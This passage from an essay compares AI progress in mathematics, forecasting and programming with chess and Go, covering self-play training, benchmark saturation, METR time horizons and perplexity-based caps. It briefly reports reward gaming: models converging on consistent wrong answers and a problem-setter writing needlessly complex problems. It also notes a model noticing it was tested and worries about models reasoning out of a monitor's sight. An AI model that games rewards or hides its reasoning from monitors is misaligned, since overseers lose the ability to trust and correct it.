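Without the filter, the model produced programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so even Python's actual output became a poor guide to the right answer. When the reward depended only on agreement, the model learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a tiny artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, a model rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, so exact rules prevented the collapse but were not enough to produce learning.

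Even with the filter, progress stopped. The model learned quickly for about 160 training steps, then more slowly, by reusing old problems, until about step 440. By the end of a filtered run, fewer than 1 percent of newly proposed problems were usable. The matched opponent was no longer supplying enough suitable problems, but nobody had shown that the solver had reached its limit.

Bailey and colleagues kept self-play going for longer in formal mathematics. They had the problem-setter write easier problems related to 3,323 target theorems, and used a third copy of the model, the guide, to judge whether each problem was relevant and clearly stated. Without the guide, the problem-setter learned to write needlessly complicated statements. More than 80 percent of its problems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the original problems, and solving them helped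 little with the targets.

After about 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could solve in four attempts each. The comparison is unequal, because the small model had trained on those problems and had about 1,600 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a better comparison. Self-play with a guide had an estimated long-run success rate 7 percent higher, and it solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary method never solved. The guide itself raised the estimated long-run rate only from 65.5 to 67.1 percent, not much more than the 1.1-point uncertainty in such estimates.

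*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that, in theory, this kind of self-play can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if theorems form a well-connected network and the problem-setter moves at random between neighbouring ones. But these could include many theorems that nobody needs, and Chen and Li propose a way to choose more varied ones.

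In Go, an opponent is rewarded for winning, which usually requires it to exploit the learner's mistakes. When a model instead sets problems for the learner to solve, it is rewarded for their difficulty, and a difficult problem can be useless. This is probably why an equal opponent has been harder to reproduce for language models than a reliable checker. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the problem-setter was the critical part of Absolute Zero, and that the original model's ability limited how far reasoning could improve. These experiments used small models, and larger ones might set better problems.

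### Why checking may set the pace

If AI can produce ideas faster than anyone can check them, checking will limit the speed of research. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Developers need measures of general ability that keep up with improving systems and still work beyond human level. Without them, self-improvement could stall, or training could reward the wrong behaviour. Go programs never had this problem, because counting territory is no harder when the players are superhuman.

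A model's average score on a broad set of tests can hide a failure on its main task. When Pu and colleagues let through 40 percent of the programs the filter should have rejected, accuracy on the main task fell below 1 percent. The average over a wider set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average might have thought the model was fine.

Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests automatically, or judging systems by progress on open-ended goals such as science. Automatic tests can be fast but may contain mistakes that a system learns to exploit. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but it provides feedback only occasionally.

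Adding AI researchers would not by itself remove this limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the historical improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. But this calculation covers only the thinking, and by Amdahl's law the experiments would still limit the overall pace.

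This limit is much stronger in some fields than in others. A proof checker can process millions of attempts, so progress in mathematics could stay fast while experiments hold up progress in chemistry. AI research falls somewhere between the two.

### How games could understate progress

Forecasts based on games could also underestimate how fast AI will progress. Improvements to a chess engine help only with chess, whereas skill in open-ended work can be useful for many tasks, including the research that produces the next AI system.

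Genewein and colleagues treat reusable products as one form of recursive self-improvement. An AI system can write a software tool, a proof or a simulator that saves work for other systems, and developers can use some of these products to train later models. AlphaZero's games were useful mainly for learning the same game, so they provided only a narrow version of this benefit.

Pu and colleagues found some direct evidence that training on one task can improve performance on others. Their model practised predicting what programs print, but with the filter on it also got better at working out a program's input and at writing code. When training collapsed, its performance collapsed on all three tasks, not just the one it had practised. These tasks are closely related, so the same training might help much less with a more distant skill, such as designing a chemistry experiment.

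## How AI progress in mathematics, forecasting and programming compares

Skills carry over most obviously in general language models, because the same model can write a proof, forecast an election and repair a program. Testers have tracked all three abilities closely since 2024, so we can compare progress in them with progress in chess and Go. Programs in those games took decades to cross the human range and kept improving after they passed the best humans. In chess, they eventually became too strong for the measures people were using.

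### Mathematics

AlphaProof and its companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Two years later, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers part of the range between those levels. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

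The gain is larger than it looks in percentages. If each problem counts as an opponent, the best model's odds of winning rose from 1:19 to about 41:1 in 14 months, an improvement of roughly 770 times, or 1,150 Elo points. Chess engines took about 20 years, starting in 1984, to improve their odds by as much. This estimate of the improvement is rough, because Epoch AI changed some of the problems and the problems differ in difficulty.

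The test has little room left to show improvement. A model with twice GPT-6 Astra's odds of success would score 98.8 percent, only 1.2 points higher. Yet that gain would about halve the error rate, and Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute if nothing else about the model improves.

AI progress continued on problems nobody had solved, which benchmarks built from known answers can't include. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

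Epoch AI has since built a test from 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Because checking is automatic, no human needs to know the answers already, but the test still has a maximum score of 68. Nobody can tell in advance whether the last few problems are slightly harder than the rest or almost impossible.

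### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
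| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Measured from the first season, the bots closed an 11-point gap with the professionals in about two years. Measuring from the second quarter of 2025 makes their progress look faster than it was, because the professionals' lead fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. That quarter was the bots' worst season, and the questions change every season.

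The tie also applies only to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Other contests support the same conclusion. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting agents, which could bias him, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

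Of the three fields, only forecasting shows a hint of slowing near the top human level. The bots gained 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then one more by summer. That one-point gain is far too small to distinguish from noise, and it covers only a few months.

Teams of unequal skill could also tie if the events are so unpredictable that extra skill barely improves a forecast. Skill did make some difference on the summer questions, since the professionals clearly beat the full team of bots. But nobody knows how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do, because nobody has seen a perfect forecaster's score.

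### Programming

METR's main measure of programming ability is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon as about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 percent range for the newer model is 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the older figure were exact, the horizon could be doubling as often as every three weeks or as rarely as every two and a half years. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR's tasks could only measure them up to a point, which the best models had nearly reached.

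METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

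Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down after that.

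METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

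There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A chess rating shows which people a program can beat, so ratings can be used to measure how long programs took to go from the level of an average player to that of the best. A 12-hour time horizon in programming shows only how long a task would take a skilled person, and an ordinary professional can finish tasks that take months. The horizon can therefore keep doubling without showing when a model passed the average programmer or the best one.

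### The climb beside chess and Go

A fair comparison needs similar starting points. The table starts each clock well inside the human range.

| Field | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Club player, 1984 | Rating passes the human record, 2006 | 22 years |
| Go | Strong amateur, 2012 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | About 5 years |
| Mathematics | Olympiad silver medal, 2024 | AI solves hundreds of important open problems, 2026 | About 2 years |
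| Forecasting | Clearly behind professionals, 2024 | Tie with professionals, 2026 | About 2 years |

The chess row comes from the Swedish rating list, whose average rate of progress implies that the best engine of 1984 was rated about 1,600. An olympiad medallist is much closer to the top of mathematics than a player rated 1,600 is to the top of chess, which explains part of the difference. The end points also differ, because solving open problems goes beyond what the best humans had managed, while the forecasting bots have only matched them.

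The answer is very different if we count from the first program. Programs were already proving theorems in the 1950s, so by this measure mathematics took about 70 years, longer than chess or Go. As in Go, most of that time passed before researchers had a powerful method.

Investment is one reason for the recent speed. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and no chess project had comparable resources. The money paid for more than ever-larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses what has driven its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that most of the gains came from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training,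 and much of the company's computing goes to experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning.

One better language model can raise the best AI results in mathematics, forecasting and programming at once, whereas chess and Go each needed their own programs. Progress in the three fields is therefore not independent, and its similar timing is weak evidence that the range of human skill is equally narrow in all three.

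The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmark. Computers can check most answers in mathematics and programming, and AI looks less impressive on the tasks that METR and Epoch AI had people judge. The best models can also rank differently in mathematics than in programming, even though both fields are checkable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

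### Whether progress slowed at human level

Epoch AI's general index comes closest to a chess rating for language models. It treats tests roughly as Elo treats opponents. A model's expected score on a test is

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Elo has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of *D*. Because different tests share one scale, a hard new test can take over when models reach the top of an old one.

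The index shows no slowdown. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. 机器之心 reports a similar trend for Claude on Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Model | Date | Index | Average gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 140.5 | 16 points a year |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 | 22 points a year |
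| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 177.4 | 30 points a year |

The last rate covers only three months, but an unreleased model had reached 186.3 by November. METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's work on AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. In chess, by contrast, progress stayed fairly steady and the engines did none of the research.

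Scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, made AI progress appear to level off just as Epoch AI's index sped up. According to Understanding AI, the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent with GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent. Draws in chess also made progress appear to level off when it had not.

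### Looking for a yardstick above human level

Chess ratings can measure skill far above human level because each game has an indisputable result, which open-ended work lacks. Epoch AI's index postpones this problem but doesn't solve it, because it works only as long as people can keep writing and marking harder tests.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that needs no judge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests comparing models by how well they predict text before developers train them further by reinforcement learning. A model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

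log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each piece of a text. A lower loss means better prediction, and zero would mean that the model was always certain and always right. The right answers come from the text itself, so the test works however capable the model is. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based on such measures, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

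OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, measured on part of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited.

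Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining why he would not rely on text prediction alone as a measure. His first objection is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists OpenAI's figures beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
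| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while text prediction hardly changed. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, those with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did (range 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading laboratories, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be smaller still, because a laboratory facing a real cap would put more effort into other methods.

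Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the figure look worse. For example, a laboratory could change the last stage of pretraining and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. This would cost almost nothing, because customers do not pay for text prediction. To make a model look worse on a capability index, the laboratory would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

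He also argues that a cap would push laboratories towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Among four Claude models with similar later training, the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's alignment audit. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

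Text prediction also has a ceiling, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Log-perplexity therefore cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows exactly how low it can go. A model's log-perplexity also doesn't show what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

Kaplan would keep text prediction as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. That is more sensible than relying on any one measure, because text prediction shows OpenAI making little progress from 2023 to 2025 and then surging, while the index shows it improving throughout.

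### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Most had been too slow.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
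| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an unusually fast takeoff, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as it described.

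The same few models caused most of these misses, so the misses are not independent. They also cover a single period in which progress sped up, and a forecaster who always expects acceleration would look accurate in any such period.

Todd's explanation of his errors is more useful than the score. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Cotra had the same difficulty with programming. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low. In Go, the programmer who extrapolated the trend came within about a year of the right date, but he did not have to choose between two trends.

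Todd also misread percentages. He later came to see a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because the odds roughly double in both cases. A forecaster who expects benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each time will therefore be surprised by how quickly they climb once models can solve a tenth of the problems.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees there had been none.
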